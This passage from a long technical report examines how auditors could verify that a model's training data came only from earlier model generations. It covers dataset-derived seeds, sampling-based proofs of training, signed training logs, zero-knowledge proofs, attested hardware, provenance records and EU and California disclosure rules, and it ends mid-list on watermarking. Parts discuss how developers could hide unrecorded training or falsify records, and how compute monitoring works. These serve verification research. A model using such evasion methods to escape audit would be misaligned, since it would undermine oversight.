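To prove that something is new, it has to contain information that nobody could have had earlier, as when a kidnapper photographs a hostage with today's newspaper. A model's starting weights can serve this purpose. They are usually random numbers that a program generates from a seed, and Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models’ Training Data*, proposed deriving the seed from the dataset:

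*s* = *H*( *H*(*d*₁) ‖ *H*(*d*₂) ‖ … ‖ *H*(*d*ₐ) ‖ *r* )

where *d*₁ to *d*ₐ are the documents and *r* is a number that the developer chooses. They wanted to stop developers from inventing a false training history, but the formula also bears on order. Nobody can compute the starting weights until the last document is in place. If the developer then adds something the trained model wrote, the seed changes, and training starts from different weights. So a model that really grew from this seed cannot have written any of its own corpus, and proving this requires no timestamp.

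The Predictor argument of Bengio and colleagues depends mainly on this protection against a model's own output. A rule against siblings also requires calendar dates. A developer could establish the earliest possible date for a model by replacing its own number *r* with public randomness. Some public services publish a fresh, unpredictable number at regular intervals. If Cedar's seed included the number from 2 March, its starting weights could not have existed before then. This would mostly benefit other developers, because anyone who had logged a corpus before 2 March could rule out Cedar as an author. If every developer did this, auditors could keep a list of models with proven earliest dates and quickly rule out most of them.

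Birch would not be cleared, because its seed would contain a number from before 1 March. That's the right result. But the method has several gaps:

- It dates only the models whose developers take part. A hidden sibling has no entry on the list, and nothing in Cedar's weights would reveal it.
- A developer could train a pilot version of Cedar in January, add its writing to the corpus, compute a new seed and train the real Cedar. The two would have different weights but might behave almost identically. If a generation means a release, the pilot is a sibling and its text breaks the rule.
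- Many models start from existing weights, as R1 did from V3-Base. A new random number could set the order of the new training data, but the inherited weights may have been producing text for months.

Finding hidden models would require monitoring the computers that could train them. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes protocols for showing that a data centre has done no frontier training. They rely on a property that ordinary use of a finished model naturally has and large training runs necessarily lack. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a broader scheme for an agreement between rival states. Devices on the network cables would record what the chips were doing, guards or sensors would watch the building, and developers would commit all their checkpoints and training data to an independent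 body. A scheme like this could show that no large run took place at the monitored sites, but it would not cover other sites, and small models need so little hardware that many could escape notice.

If "generation" means a training run, a secret model finished before Cedar's training began doesn't undermine the claim. If "generation" means a release, the auditor has to find every unreleased sibling, finished or not.

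### Late texts by early models

A corpus that passes the date test cannot contain text from any model that came later, but a text can fail the test and still satisfy the ordering claim. Suppose that in July 2026 a teacher asks Ash, an earlier model, to explain chemical bonds and posts the answer online. Cedar's checkpoints have been producing text since March, so the date doesn't rule out Cedar as the author. The same problem affects a newspaper article that a journalist wrote that month without AI. A developer who relied on dates alone would have to discard all human writing after the cutoff too.

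A commitment also gives only the latest date at which a text could have been written. If someone crawled a page in 2021 but nobody logged its fingerprint until 2026, the commitment proves only that the page existed by 2026. The dates printed on web pages are too unreliable to prove an earlier date. Organisations that run crawls could avoid this in future by logging a root as soon as each crawl ends.

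To clear a late text, an auditor needs evidence of which model wrote it. When a developer generates synthetic data itself, it can log the generator's weights before the new model's training begins, and keep the prompts and random seeds. The auditor then reruns a sample of the prompts and checks that they produce the same text. This check requires some care because chips don't always reproduce a calculation exactly.

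The developer could instead supply a cryptographic proof that the committed weights produced the text. The fastest system listed in the review *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) is from the company Attestable, which reports 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model on one H100 chip. At that speed, the 8 trillion synthetic tokens made for Arcee's Trinity models would take one chip about 4,800 years, or 10,000 chips about six months. Rerunning a sample is more practical. Neither method helps with text from the open web, which comes without weights, prompts or seeds.

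### Checking the training by sampling

A developer could commit to a spotless corpus and train on something else. Choi and colleagues called the task of ruling this out proof-of-training-data. In their protocol, the developer gives the auditor a transcript containing the data, the code, the training settings and the checkpoints saved along the way. The auditor then carries out several checks:

1. Hash the dataset to recover the seed, and confirm that it gives the reported starting weights and order of documents.
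2. Take about 1% of the documents from each segment of training and test whether the next checkpoint predicts them unusually well.
3. Compare how far the weights moved in each segment, looking for unexplained jumps.
4. Retrain any suspicious segments, along with a few random ones, and compare the results with the reported checkpoints.

The second check relies on language models briefly becoming better at predicting text they have just trained on, then partly forgetting it. Choi and colleagues measure this effect by subtracting the prediction error on the document from the average error on held-out text. The difference should jump at the checkpoint right after the segment containing the document.

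A verifier can also use the jump to detect when a developer has skipped data it claimed to use. The verifier sets a threshold of improvement that 10% of held-out documents fall below. Skipped documents behave like held-out ones, so about 10% of them fall below it as well. If 3% of all the claimed documents fall below the threshold, the developer skipped at most about 30% of them. In tests on GPT-2, this bound separated honest training from runs that secretly left out as little as 5% of a segment.

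The checks need little compute. For every document sampled, the auditor makes about four error measurements, each using a third as much compute as training on a document. Sampling 1% of the documents therefore takes 4 × 1% × ⅓, or about 1.3% of the original training compute, not counting any retraining. The largest model that Choi and colleagues trained for their experiments had only 124 million parameters, though they also tested public checkpoints of models with up to a billion. They found that the memory effect grew clearer with size.

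The protocol's serious weakness for proving the ordering claim is that it can miss added data. An auditor can test whether a model remembers a document only if the auditor has the document. When Choi and colleagues secretly added 50% more text to one segment, the memory test did not detect it. The weights did move further than expected, both in that case and when the addition was only 5% but of a different kind of data (code from GitHub). But the protocol would miss a modest addition to a few segments, and one forbidden document is enough to make the claim false. The protocol also requires the developer to trust the auditor with its data and weights.

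The protocol does not cover reinforcement learning, because the seed depends on the full dataset and on-policy data does not exist when training starts. It can handle data that arrives in large batches, with a new seed for each, so it could cover several stages of pretraining and fine-tuning.

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) record training as it happens. At every update, their software fingerprints the batch of data and the weights before and after, then adds the result to a signed chain. An extra, unrecorded update would break the chain, because the weights at the end of one entry must match those at the start of the next. The software also replays about 1% of updates to check that the recorded data produced the recorded change. For a model with 2 billion parameters on two chips, the software made training at most 19% slower and used at most 11% more memory.

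In their tests, the system reliably caught added data that the 2023 method missed, in amounts that other researchers have found are enough to poison a model. The ordering claim leaves less room for missed changes. If a developer swaps the data inside one update and only replay could reveal it, the auditor will miss the swap 99 times out of 100. If the developer did this 300 times, the auditor would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one swap. The practical version also relies on a disguised program that runs on the developer's own machine, and it assumes that the developer cannot forge the program's behaviour.

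A record of this kind could include on-policy batches, since an update works the same way whoever wrote the text. It would prove that the model trained on those answers at that step. To prove that the model also wrote them, the system would have to record text generation too, and Liu and Sharma have so far built it only for training.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone verify that a computation was correct without seeing its private inputs. A developer could use one to prove that its committed weights came from running a stated procedure on its committed dataset, while keeping the weights and the data secret. The auditor would not have to rely on samples.

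To make such a proof, the developer rewrites every calculation as equations over whole numbers, keeping only the remainders after division by a large prime. The proof must pass random checks that a false result would almost certainly fail. Checking takes seconds at most, but producing the proof is slow. AI chips are fast because they use imprecise 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. The proofs need exact arithmetic on larger numbers and must account for every intermediate value. Xia and colleagues note that proving one step of light fine-tuning on a 7-billion-parameter model uses about 2.9 terabytes of chip memory in total, which fits on one chip only because the software handles one layer at a time.

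Proving that training was done as claimed has become faster, mainly for fine-tuning. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presented a system that took about 15 minutes per training step for a small image-recognition network. A year later, *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved complete steps of LoRA fine-tuning on language models with up to 13 billion parameters. According to Xia and colleagues, each step took between two and four minutes to prove, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that rate, one chip could prove a 1,000-step fine-tuning run on the largest model in about three days, which would be practical for a developer. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per step for proofs tied to a dataset commitment that also covers sources and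 licences, but Xia and colleagues could find no model size for that result.

However, these proofs take the base model as given, so even a perfect proof that someone fine-tuned it on clean data would not show what it had learned from before. Proving all of pretraining is still far too expensive. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate that existing methods would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000, which means that proving a $100 million run would cost $50 trillion.

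Some newer work needs less computation because it proves less. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) takes about two minutes to prove how well a committed 13-billion-parameter model predicts text that the auditor picks after the commitment. Although the title includes "proof of training", the method deliberately leaves the training data out of what it proves, so it cannot establish order.

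Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proving a random sample of steps from a full pretraining run. During training, the chips would log Merkle roots of their intermediate results. When the auditor picked a step, the developer would rerun it and prove that the rerun matched the logged values. Independent devices on the network cables would record the traffic between machines, since otherwise a developer could log consistent values for a run that never happened. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate this would add 2–10% to the cost of training a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B. Most of the added cost would come from forcing the chips to give exactly repeatable results.

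Nobody has built the system. Its designers list 13 unsolved problems and expect a working demonstration to take about three years. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models. Mixture-of-experts models use only part of their weights for each token, and several of the largest current models are of this type. With on-policy data, the developer would also need to prove that the current weights generated each answer before being trained on it. At Attestable's speed, one chip would take about three years to prove R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers if each were 1,000 tokens long.

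### Attested hardware

Some chips have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the computer's owner cannot read or alter. When a program starts there, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the program and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. In a process called attestation, an outsider can check this signature to learn which program is running.

Attestation alone doesn't show what data the program reads, so to support the ordering claim, the training program has to check each document against the committed Merkle root, refuse anything that doesn't match, and sign the fingerprint of the final weights. The auditor can inspect the program in advance and then compare the signed fingerprint with the weights the developer uses. Unlike the sampling methods, this would cover every training step.

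Confidential computing slows training modestly on a single machine. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared training with and without this protection on eight Nvidia B200 chips. For a 41-billion-parameter model, a step went from 13.95 to 15.8 seconds, or 13% longer. The slowdown was 24% when the same model used 8-bit numbers, and 11% for a mixture-of-experts model of about 43 billion parameters. The calculations ran at full speed, and the delay came from encrypting the traffic between chips.

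As recently as April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* described protected computing on these chips as limited to one chip at a time. Frontier training runs use thousands of chips across many machines, but Asad and Grunseid measured only one machine. They warn that communication between machines will be harder, because the protection blocks the direct route from a chip to the network and sends data through the main processor instead. They also assumed the hardware was secure and did not measure the overhead of attestation. For older equipment, *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) suggests a compromise in which a protected processor holds the model and rechecks samples of the work that ordinary chips do.

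The auditor also has to trust the manufacturer. That may be acceptable for a company checking its supplier, but Cankaya thinks rival states are unlikely to trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments or their own. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that chips designed specifically for verification would take six to ten years to develop and install.

Attested hardware handles on-policy data better than the other methods. The same inspected program could generate the answers, score them and train on them, so its signature would confirm that every answer came from inside the run. A model that searches the live web during training would still bring in pages that nobody had committed to beforehand. The hardware could log the pages' fingerprints, but it could not identify who or what had written the pages.

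## What do dataset records and legal disclosures say about which models wrote the data?

Fingerprints and timestamps can establish what a corpus contained and when, but someone still has to record which model produced each synthetic document. The best time to do this is while the model is running, because a year later the company hosting the model may have replaced it, and the developer may have merged its output into other datasets.

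### What a record needs

A provenance record that supports the ordering claim needs at least five fields for each AI-written document:

- the exact version of the model that wrote it, preferably with a fingerprint of the weights, because one product name can cover many checkpoints
- the date of generation
- the prompt and any source text the model worked from, because a rewrite usually keeps some of the original's words
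- any later edits, with the person or model that made each one
- a link to the generating model's own data record, which gives the date its weights became final and the data it trained on

An auditor needs the date in the last field to decide whether the generating model came earlier. The training data matters if the guarantee must cover a series of models, each built only from earlier ones.

These records would take up little storage compared with the documents themselves. At 500 bytes each, records for ten billion documents would fill 5 terabytes.

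### One document, two generations of models

Cedar, the invented model, began training on 8 March 2026, and a model counts as earlier if its weights were final before that day. Suppose Cedar's corpus includes a lesson on chemical bonds. Ash, an earlier model, wrote the lesson by reworking an answer from a dataset that Cedar's developer already had. Maple, another company's model, wrote that answer.

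| Field | Lesson in Cedar's corpus | Answer that Ash reworked |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Ash, with a fingerprint of its weights | "maple-latest" |
| Date | 24 February 2026 | 12 February 2026 |
| Prompt and source | "Turn this answer into a lesson", plus the answer | A student's question |
| Later edits | Spelling corrections by a script | None |
| Model's own record | Weights final on 2 June 2025 | Missing |

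The middle column alone isn't enough to check the lesson, because the lesson also keeps several of Maple's sentences. Ash passes, since it was finished nine months before Cedar's training began, but Maple may not. The name "maple-latest" is an alias that Maple's developer redirects whenever it has a newer model. On 12 February it could have pointed to Maple 1, whose weights had been final since 2024, or to a preview of Maple 2, which was still in training in April. The lesson satisfies the ordering claim only if Maple 1 wrote the answer. To find out, the auditor would have to ask Maple's developer when it redirected the alias, and the developer may not have kept a log or be willing to share it.

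Each gap like this multiplies the number of possible histories for a document. If a document passed through three models and the records leave two possible versions of each, it has eight possible histories. The auditor can confirm the claim only if it holds in all eight.

The missing record of Ash's own training data would matter to Cedar's claim only if a generation means a release. The auditor would then also have to rule out loops like the one between DeepSeek's V3 and R1, where each product had trained on the other's text, and that requires knowing what Ash trained on. If a generation means a training run, the claim doesn't depend on this record, because Ash couldn't have learned anything after its weights were final.

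### Dataset cards and open corpora

Most dataset documentation describes a dataset as a whole. *Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution* (Chang and Zhu, 2026) notes that the established frameworks for dataset cards concentrate on what the data contains, how people collected it, its intended use and its limitations. A card might state that GPT-4 wrote a million answers without mentioning that generating them took six months and that the name "GPT-4" referred to two different versions during that time.

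In 2013, the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, published PROV, a machine-readable format that can record the missing links. It lets developers describe files, the processes that used or produced them, the people or programs responsible, and relations between them such as "was derived from". PROV could record the whole history of Cedar's chemistry lesson. But a PROV file is still valid if it identifies the model only as "maple-latest", without a specific version.

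The Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer research project, audited more than 1,800 text datasets. Longpre and colleagues published the audit in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2024. On popular dataset-hosting sites, they found that more than 70% of licences were missing, with error rates above 50%. These figures don't cover generating models, but a licence is much easier to record, because a single line applies to the whole dataset and the publisher has a legal reason to get it right. People are probably no better at recording which checkpoint wrote each row.

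Some open corpora name the models that generated them. Cosmopedia, which the AI company Hugging Face released in 2024, contains about 30 million synthetic textbook chapters, blog posts, stories and other texts. Hugging Face named Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct-v0.1 as the generator of the whole corpus and published each text with its prompt and the kind of source the prompt drew on. Mixtral's weights have been public since December 2023, so anyone can fingerprint them, and they were clearly final before the training of any later model began. Mixtral's developer, Mistral AI, has not published its training data, so outsiders can't trace whether other models wrote some of that data, but this hardly matters for showing only that Mixtral is older than a model later trained on Cosmopedia.

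The origin of data is harder to verify when a closed model wrote it. The developers of Olmo Hybrid disclosed that GPT-4.1 wrote many of their reasoning traces, but only OpenAI could confirm which weights produced them. A developer who expects an audit would do well to choose teachers with public weights, even if a closed model would write slightly better answers.

### What synthetic-data tools log

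A tool that generates synthetic data could fill in most of the record automatically. *NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source tool that Nvidia has used to make training data for its Nemotron models. The user designs a dataset column by column. One column might hold a randomly chosen topic, another a question that a model writes about it, and another a second model's score for the question. The tool works out how the columns depend on each other, sends the requests to the models and saves the results. If the user publishes the dataset on Hugging Face through the tool, the upload includes the configuration file, so other people can inspect the design and run it again.

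Greco and colleagues recommend keeping an "auditable recipe" that includes seed identifiers, prompt templates, inference settings, scoring rules for judges, and "model aliases and versions where available". This covers much of what an auditor would want, but "where available" means that the most important field, the model aliases and versions, may be incomplete. In this tool, an alias is a label for a role, such as writer or judge, which the configuration ties to a particular model and service. The company running the service can change the model while the configuration stays the same. Greco and colleagues acknowledge that changes in outside services can make it impossible to regenerate exactly the same data. Their list also omits the date of generation, which might have helped an auditor work out which model an alias referred to at the time.

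Details about which model wrote a text can also get separated from the text. Greco and colleagues show a finished record that pairs a plain-language request with a database query. The record includes the query language, the difficulty, the result of a validity check and a relevance score, but not the model that wrote the query. An auditor would need the configuration file to identify the model, and a developer who mixes this dataset with fifty others may not keep that file.

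A record can name the generating model and still include text that the model didn't write. For one Nemotron dataset, a model answered difficult questions by searching the live web, and the training examples include what those searches returned. About 7,000 search sessions passed the quality checks, with an average of about 12 tool calls each, or some 84,000 in all. The sessions also preserve the web addresses of supporting pages, but an address doesn't show whether a person or a model wrote the page.

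The tool is better at recording what happened to text after a model wrote it. For a dataset of database queries, Nvidia generated 300,000 candidates and kept 96,500 after automated checks and scoring by five model judges. A user can also keep the rejected candidates and their scores. An auditor could use those to see how the judges shaped the dataset, which matters for the stronger reading of the ordering claim because it covers influence as well as authorship.

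### An audit of synthetic speech

In October 2026, Chang and Zhu published an audit of synthetic Japanese speech from their own company, Blossom AI, to test how much an auditor can learn from records like these. The recordings are invented handovers between care workers. People wrote 32 scenarios, and models turned each one into a structured note, a checklist of facts and a script. Speech software then read the scripts aloud in several voices. The company also planted omissions and false statements in some copies.

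Chang and Zhu describe the history of a training example as a chain:

*z* → *x* → *m* → *r* → *b*

Here *z* is the source, *x* the generated example, *m* the list of items in a particular version of the dataset, *r* a training run and *b* something the trained model does. The paper is mainly about tracing a model's behaviour back to its data, but the ordering claim depends on the first arrow, from *z* to *x*. The paper shows why an auditor can't reconstruct that arrow later. Source *z* may have produced the example, or a different source may have produced exactly the same example and someone labelled it *z* afterwards. Unless the record distinguishes "generated from" from other kinds of link, the stored files are identical in both cases, so no analysis of them can show which happened.

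The audit had five passes:

1. Check that every item has an identifier and the required fields.
2. Join the records for each item's source, text, checklist and audio.
3. Establish who or what produced each quality label, and what effect the label had.
4. Check the number of items in each dataset version, how the versions relate, and whether any scenario appears in both the training and the test data.
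5. List what is known about how each item was generated, who can have access to it and under what licence.

Much of the record was complete and consistent. All 113 recordings chosen for review, about 93 minutes of speech, had matching audio, transcripts, notes and checklists, and only one note had an empty field. The company had frozen two versions of its training dataset, with 221 and 313 clips. The second contained everything in the first, and neither had a scenario in both its training and test data. Two fine-tuning runs had used the same 182 clips, and both sets of test outputs matched exactly the 39 clips the company had held back. Chang and Zhu could therefore trace the data forwards from the dataset to the models' outputs.

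The records were too incomplete to trace every item back to its source. They listed the generating models by alias instead of dated version, so they could not show which version had written a given note. Individual clips carried no record of which speech software or which version of the generating code had made them. One prompt that a model used to check the text had no version number, so the exact prompt could not be identified. A merged file also did not show which scenarios some items came from.

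This dataset was tiny, and its auditors worked for the company that made it and wrote a paper on provenance. They still lacked the exact model version, the field most needed to show that the data came only from earlier model generations. Developers with billions of documents are unlikely to have kept better records unless they made a deliberate effort.

Chang and Zhu propose a remedy that is mostly routine record-keeping. They would store a fingerprint of each item and its source, along with the versions of the model, prompt and code, whether the item passed the filters, and which dataset version and training run it went into. They would also use separate labels for "generated from", "selected into" and "trained on", to distinguish a model that wrote an item from one that only helped to choose it.

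### What the EU makes developers disclose

The EU's AI Act now requires some disclosure of the models that generated training data. Anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market must publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form of this summary, which covers every stage from pretraining to fine-tuning.

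Section 2.5 of the form covers synthetic data that the developer made or commissioned. If the models that generated the data are on the market, the developer must name them and link to those models' summaries, if they exist. For any other model, including the developer's own unreleased ones, the Commission asks only for "information about" the model. This includes a general description of the model's training data, if the developer knows it, but only as far as it is needed to let people exercise their legal rights or to stop developers from evading the rest of the form.

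A reader could in principle follow the links from model to model, but the form doesn't require the exact version of each generating model. Section 1.2 requires the "versioned model name" of the model that the summary covers (the Commission's example is Llama 3.1-405B), while Section 2.5 requires only "the name" of each generating model and not the date when it generated the text. Elsewhere, the form includes dates for the covered model's arrival on the EU market, the most recent data collection and the period of web crawling, but none of these shows when training began or when a generating model's weights became final.

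Some AI-written text also escapes Section 2.5 altogether:

- The section covers training "directly on the outputs of another AI model". On-policy text comes from the model itself, so on a natural reading the developer doesn't have to report it there.
- It excludes the use of AI to "clean or enrich data". Correcting a page's formatting clearly qualifies. A developer might argue that rephrasing a page does too, and leave a large share of its synthetic data out of the section.
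- Synthetic text in a public dataset belongs in Section 2.1, where the developer names large datasets and links to them but doesn't have to name the models that wrote them.

Developers have to disclose even less about private datasets. For data licensed commercially from rightsholders, they tick a box and state whether it is text, images, audio or video. They have to name private datasets from other suppliers only if those datasets are already publicly known. Otherwise, they give a general description of the contents. If a supplier used a model to write some of the text before selling it, the summary could easily omit the model's name.

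Developers also don't have to disclose how much of their text came from models. On the form, they only choose one of three sizes for all their text together: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion. A developer who had trained on 2 billion tokens would tick the same box as the developers of Olmo 3, who used up to 5.9 trillion.

These omissions fit the law's purpose. The Commission wrote the form largely to help copyright holders and people whose personal data was used in training, while protecting developers' trade secrets. It mentions distillation as a matter of fair competition. It did not design the form for auditors who want to know the order of models.

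The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. It can check whether a developer has completed the form correctly and ask for changes, but it will not check whether particular content went into training. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to provide a summary, and they may explain any gaps left by information they can't recover despite their best efforts.

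### Following the links back from GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2 September 2026) names the company's own models in its entry for synthetic data, "including GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4". All three have lower version numbers than GPT-6 Astra, as the ordering claim requires if a generation means a numbered release.

The word "including" means the list may be incomplete, though. In the next box, OpenAI says it also used "specialized internal and third-party models". It describes their purpose, such as writing examples for coding, reasoning and safety training, but gives no names, versions or dates. An auditor who defines generations by release order couldn't assign a number to an internal model that never went on sale. Such a model could also have been an early checkpoint of GPT-6 Astra, which the summary neither suggests nor rules out.

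If a generation means a training run, even the named models may not belong to an earlier generation. AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.6 Luna* (2026), part of a project that reviews these summaries, gives 9 July 2026 as that model's release date. GPT-6 Astra reached the EU market eight weeks later, on 3 September. OpenAI doesn't state when it began training GPT-6 Astra, so an outsider can't tell whether GPT-5.6 was finished by then. With releases so close together, the two training runs may well have overlapped.

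OpenAI identifies the generating models less precisely for an older model than for a newer one. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) names only GPT-5.4, followed by the same sentence about internal and third-party models. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) lists only "GPT-5, o-series models, and GPT-4 family models". OpenAI released models under the GPT-4 name over about two years, so "GPT-4 family" could mean any of many checkpoints. The template's wording permits this, because a family name arguably counts as a name.

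User data raises a similar difficulty. OpenAI states in the GPT-6 Astra summary that it may train on people's interactions with products such as ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, unless they opt out. These interactions normally include the model's replies, but Section 2.4, where developers report this data, has no box for which model wrote them. A user who talked to ChatGPT in July could have contributed text from GPT-5.6 or a much older model. A reader of the summary can't tell which, though OpenAI could check its logs.

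OpenAI also applies each summary to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", so the label GPT-5.5 may refer to several sets of weights, even when OpenAI fills in the template correctly.

### Grading the summaries

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) was the first systematic review of these documents, and it came before most large developers had published any. A search in January 2026 found four labelled summaries, all from smaller developers, and none from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The review also included a fifth document, a data card for Microsoft's Phi-4 that resembled the template but did not claim to be an official summary.

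The low number was typical of the field. An earlier analysis they cite found that only 44.2% of the models on Hugging Face had any model card.

Blankvoort and colleagues broke the template into 242 small questions, 28 of them about synthetic data and other sources. An evaluator gave each answer 0, half a point or a full point, and a second person checked the scores. Important questions carried more weight. "Transparency" combined clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, while "usefulness" covered how easily readers could find and understand the information.

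| Model | Developer | Synthetic and other data: transparency | Synthetic and other data: usefulness | Overall grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 60% | 0% | B+, B+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 100% | not scored | A, A+ |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 100% | 100% | B+, C+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 9% | 0% | D, F |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 100% | not scored | B+, A |

The overall grades are for transparency and usefulness, in that order. SmolLM3 got low marks for synthetic data partly because Hugging Face filled in the form incorrectly, leaving out the box for models on the market and naming those models in the box for other models. An auditor tracing the data could still have found the names, so the score understates how useful the entry could be. Phi-4's document had deeper problems. In the field for whether the developer used public data, Microsoft wrote that it follows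 all relevant laws on personal information.

A high score doesn't guarantee that a document is accurate either, because Blankvoort and colleagues graded the documents without auditing the training data behind them. A false but well-written entry could have received full marks. Five documents are also too few to show what developers generally do.

AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* has since grown to cover 80 summaries, and it describes vague and incomplete information in them. It also cites press reports that the AI Office is investigating whether developers have complied. An investigation might improve the worst summaries, but even a fully compliant one would lack the model versions and dates that an auditor needs.

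### California's AB 2013

California's disclosure law, AB 2013, took effect in January 2026. It applies to generative AI systems that Californians can use, including free ones, and to substantial updates to those systems. According to AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), developers must publish a high-level dataset summary that covers 12 topics.

One legal disclosure is whether the developer used, or continues to use, "synthetic data generation". The developer may explain why it needed the synthetic data but doesn't have to name the model that produced it. The definition is also somewhat dated, since it refers to artificial data that shares some statistical characteristics with "seed data". That fits a table of invented patients based on real ones better than it fits a chatbot's answer to a new question.

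California does ask for some useful dates, namely the period in which the developer collected the data and the date when it first used each dataset in development. The two laws have different gaps:

| What an auditor needs | EU summary | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version of the generating model | Name only, if the model is on the market | Not required |
| Date of generation | Not required | Period of data collection |
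| Prompt and source text | Not required | Not required |
| Later edits | Not required for each item | Whether and why the developer modified the datasets |
| Generating model's own record | Link to its summary, where available | Not required |
| Start of training | Not required | Dates when the developer first used the datasets |

An auditor with both documents could match a model's name in one with a date in the other, but the California disclosures tend to be too general for that. Goodwin (2026) reports that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic identified a specific dataset. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* confirms that the company uses synthetic data but describes its systems collectively. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) goes slightly further by mentioning "synthetic distilled data", which implies that there was a teacher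 model.

Elon Musk's AI company xAI is trying to overturn California's AI disclosure law. It argues that the law compels speech in breach of the First Amendment, is too vague, and takes xAI's property by forcing it to reveal trade secrets. California replies that the summaries are ordinary factual information about a product. A federal judge refused to block the law in March 2026, and xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. At the hearing on 18 November, the judges seemed sceptical of xAI's case (Atkins, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, 2026). The court had published no decision by 28 November, and developers still had to comply (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026).

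The appeal concerns only temporary relief, but legal experts in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* worry that a broad First Amendment ruling for xAI would endanger other AI disclosure laws, including safety disclosure laws in California, Illinois and New York. The trade-secret argument is the most relevant to provenance records. Popular AI reports that xAI told the court rivals could learn what data to collect from even a partial account of its sources. They could learn far more from a record of every prompt and teacher model. Developers are therefore more likely to accept detailed records if only an auditor sees them than if they have to publish them.

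### Why false records are hard to catch

Suppose Cedar's developer kept a truthful record with all five fields for every synthetic document. An auditor could then confirm the ordering claim for those documents by comparing dates. With a commitment to the whole corpus, the auditor could also check that no document lacked a record. The difficulty would be the documents that the developer had copied from the web and marked "author unknown" or, worse, "human", because a developer can honestly report where it found a page without knowing who wrote it.

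Suppose that a test version of Cedar wrote some of the documents and the developer entered Ash's name instead. The text and its fingerprint stay the same, and the false entry looks just like millions of true ones. Similarly, in Chang and Zhu's example, two different histories leave identical files. Sealing the record cryptographically would prove how old the entry is, but wouldn't reveal that it is false.

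Rerunning a sample of the prompts could expose a false model name in a dataset record, if the developer kept everything needed to do so. With a hosted model, however, a mismatch might only mean that the hosting company has since changed the model. Rerunning prompts also can't check a record that falsely says a person wrote the data, because the record names no model to run.

Careless errors are easier to find. OpenAI's summaries for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 say its web crawling began in about 2018, but its summary for GPT-6 Astra says March 2013, more than two years before the company was founded. The earlier date may include older archives, or it may be a typo. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference, so readers can see that the dates conflict but can't tell which is right. Reviewers make mistakes too. AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.5* (2026) gives the model's publication date as August 2025, but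 OpenAI says the model was placed on the EU market in April 2026.

For the same review, the lab evaluated and archived a GPT-5.5 summary last updated on 26 June 2026. OpenAI's version of 29 July is still labelled "v1" and doesn't link to an earlier version, though the template provides for such links. The changes may have been trivial, but a developer that can replace a disclosure without recording the change can also correct an awkward entry once someone starts asking about it. Copies archived by outsiders make that riskier for the developer.

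A developer that lied carefully would name the same plausible model and date in every document. To expose the lie, an investigator would need evidence that the developer didn't write, such as logs from the company that provided the teacher model, showing who had used it and when.

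## Does a watermark show which model generation wrote a text?

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's word choices that a detector can find with a secret key. Unlike a provenance record, which stays in the developer's files, a watermark is part of the text, so it could still identify the source of a page that people have copied and reposted many times. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI now watermark at least some of the text their models write. As far as their public documents show, these watermarks identify the company but not the model, and checking that training data came only from earlier generations requires knowing which model wrote it.

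### How a key leaves a pattern in a text

At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a probability, and software then picks one at random. Often several tokens would do equally well. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of "The weather today was cold and", which the model could continue with "overcast" or "grey". A watermark changes the source of the randomness in such choices. The software combines a secret key with the last few tokens and uses the result to influence the choice. The words look as random as before to a reader, but anyone with the key can work out which words were favoured at each point and check how often they appear there.

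Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, proposed a scheme of this kind in 2022. Dathathri and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a more elaborate one, SynthID-Text, in *Nature*, in 2024, and Anthropic uses a version of it. SynthID-Text settles each choice with a knockout tournament:

1. For each round, the software hashes a key, the preceding tokens (usually four) and a candidate for the next token, which gives the candidate a bit, 0 or 1.
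2. It draws a large set of candidates from the model's own probabilities, so a likely word appears many times.
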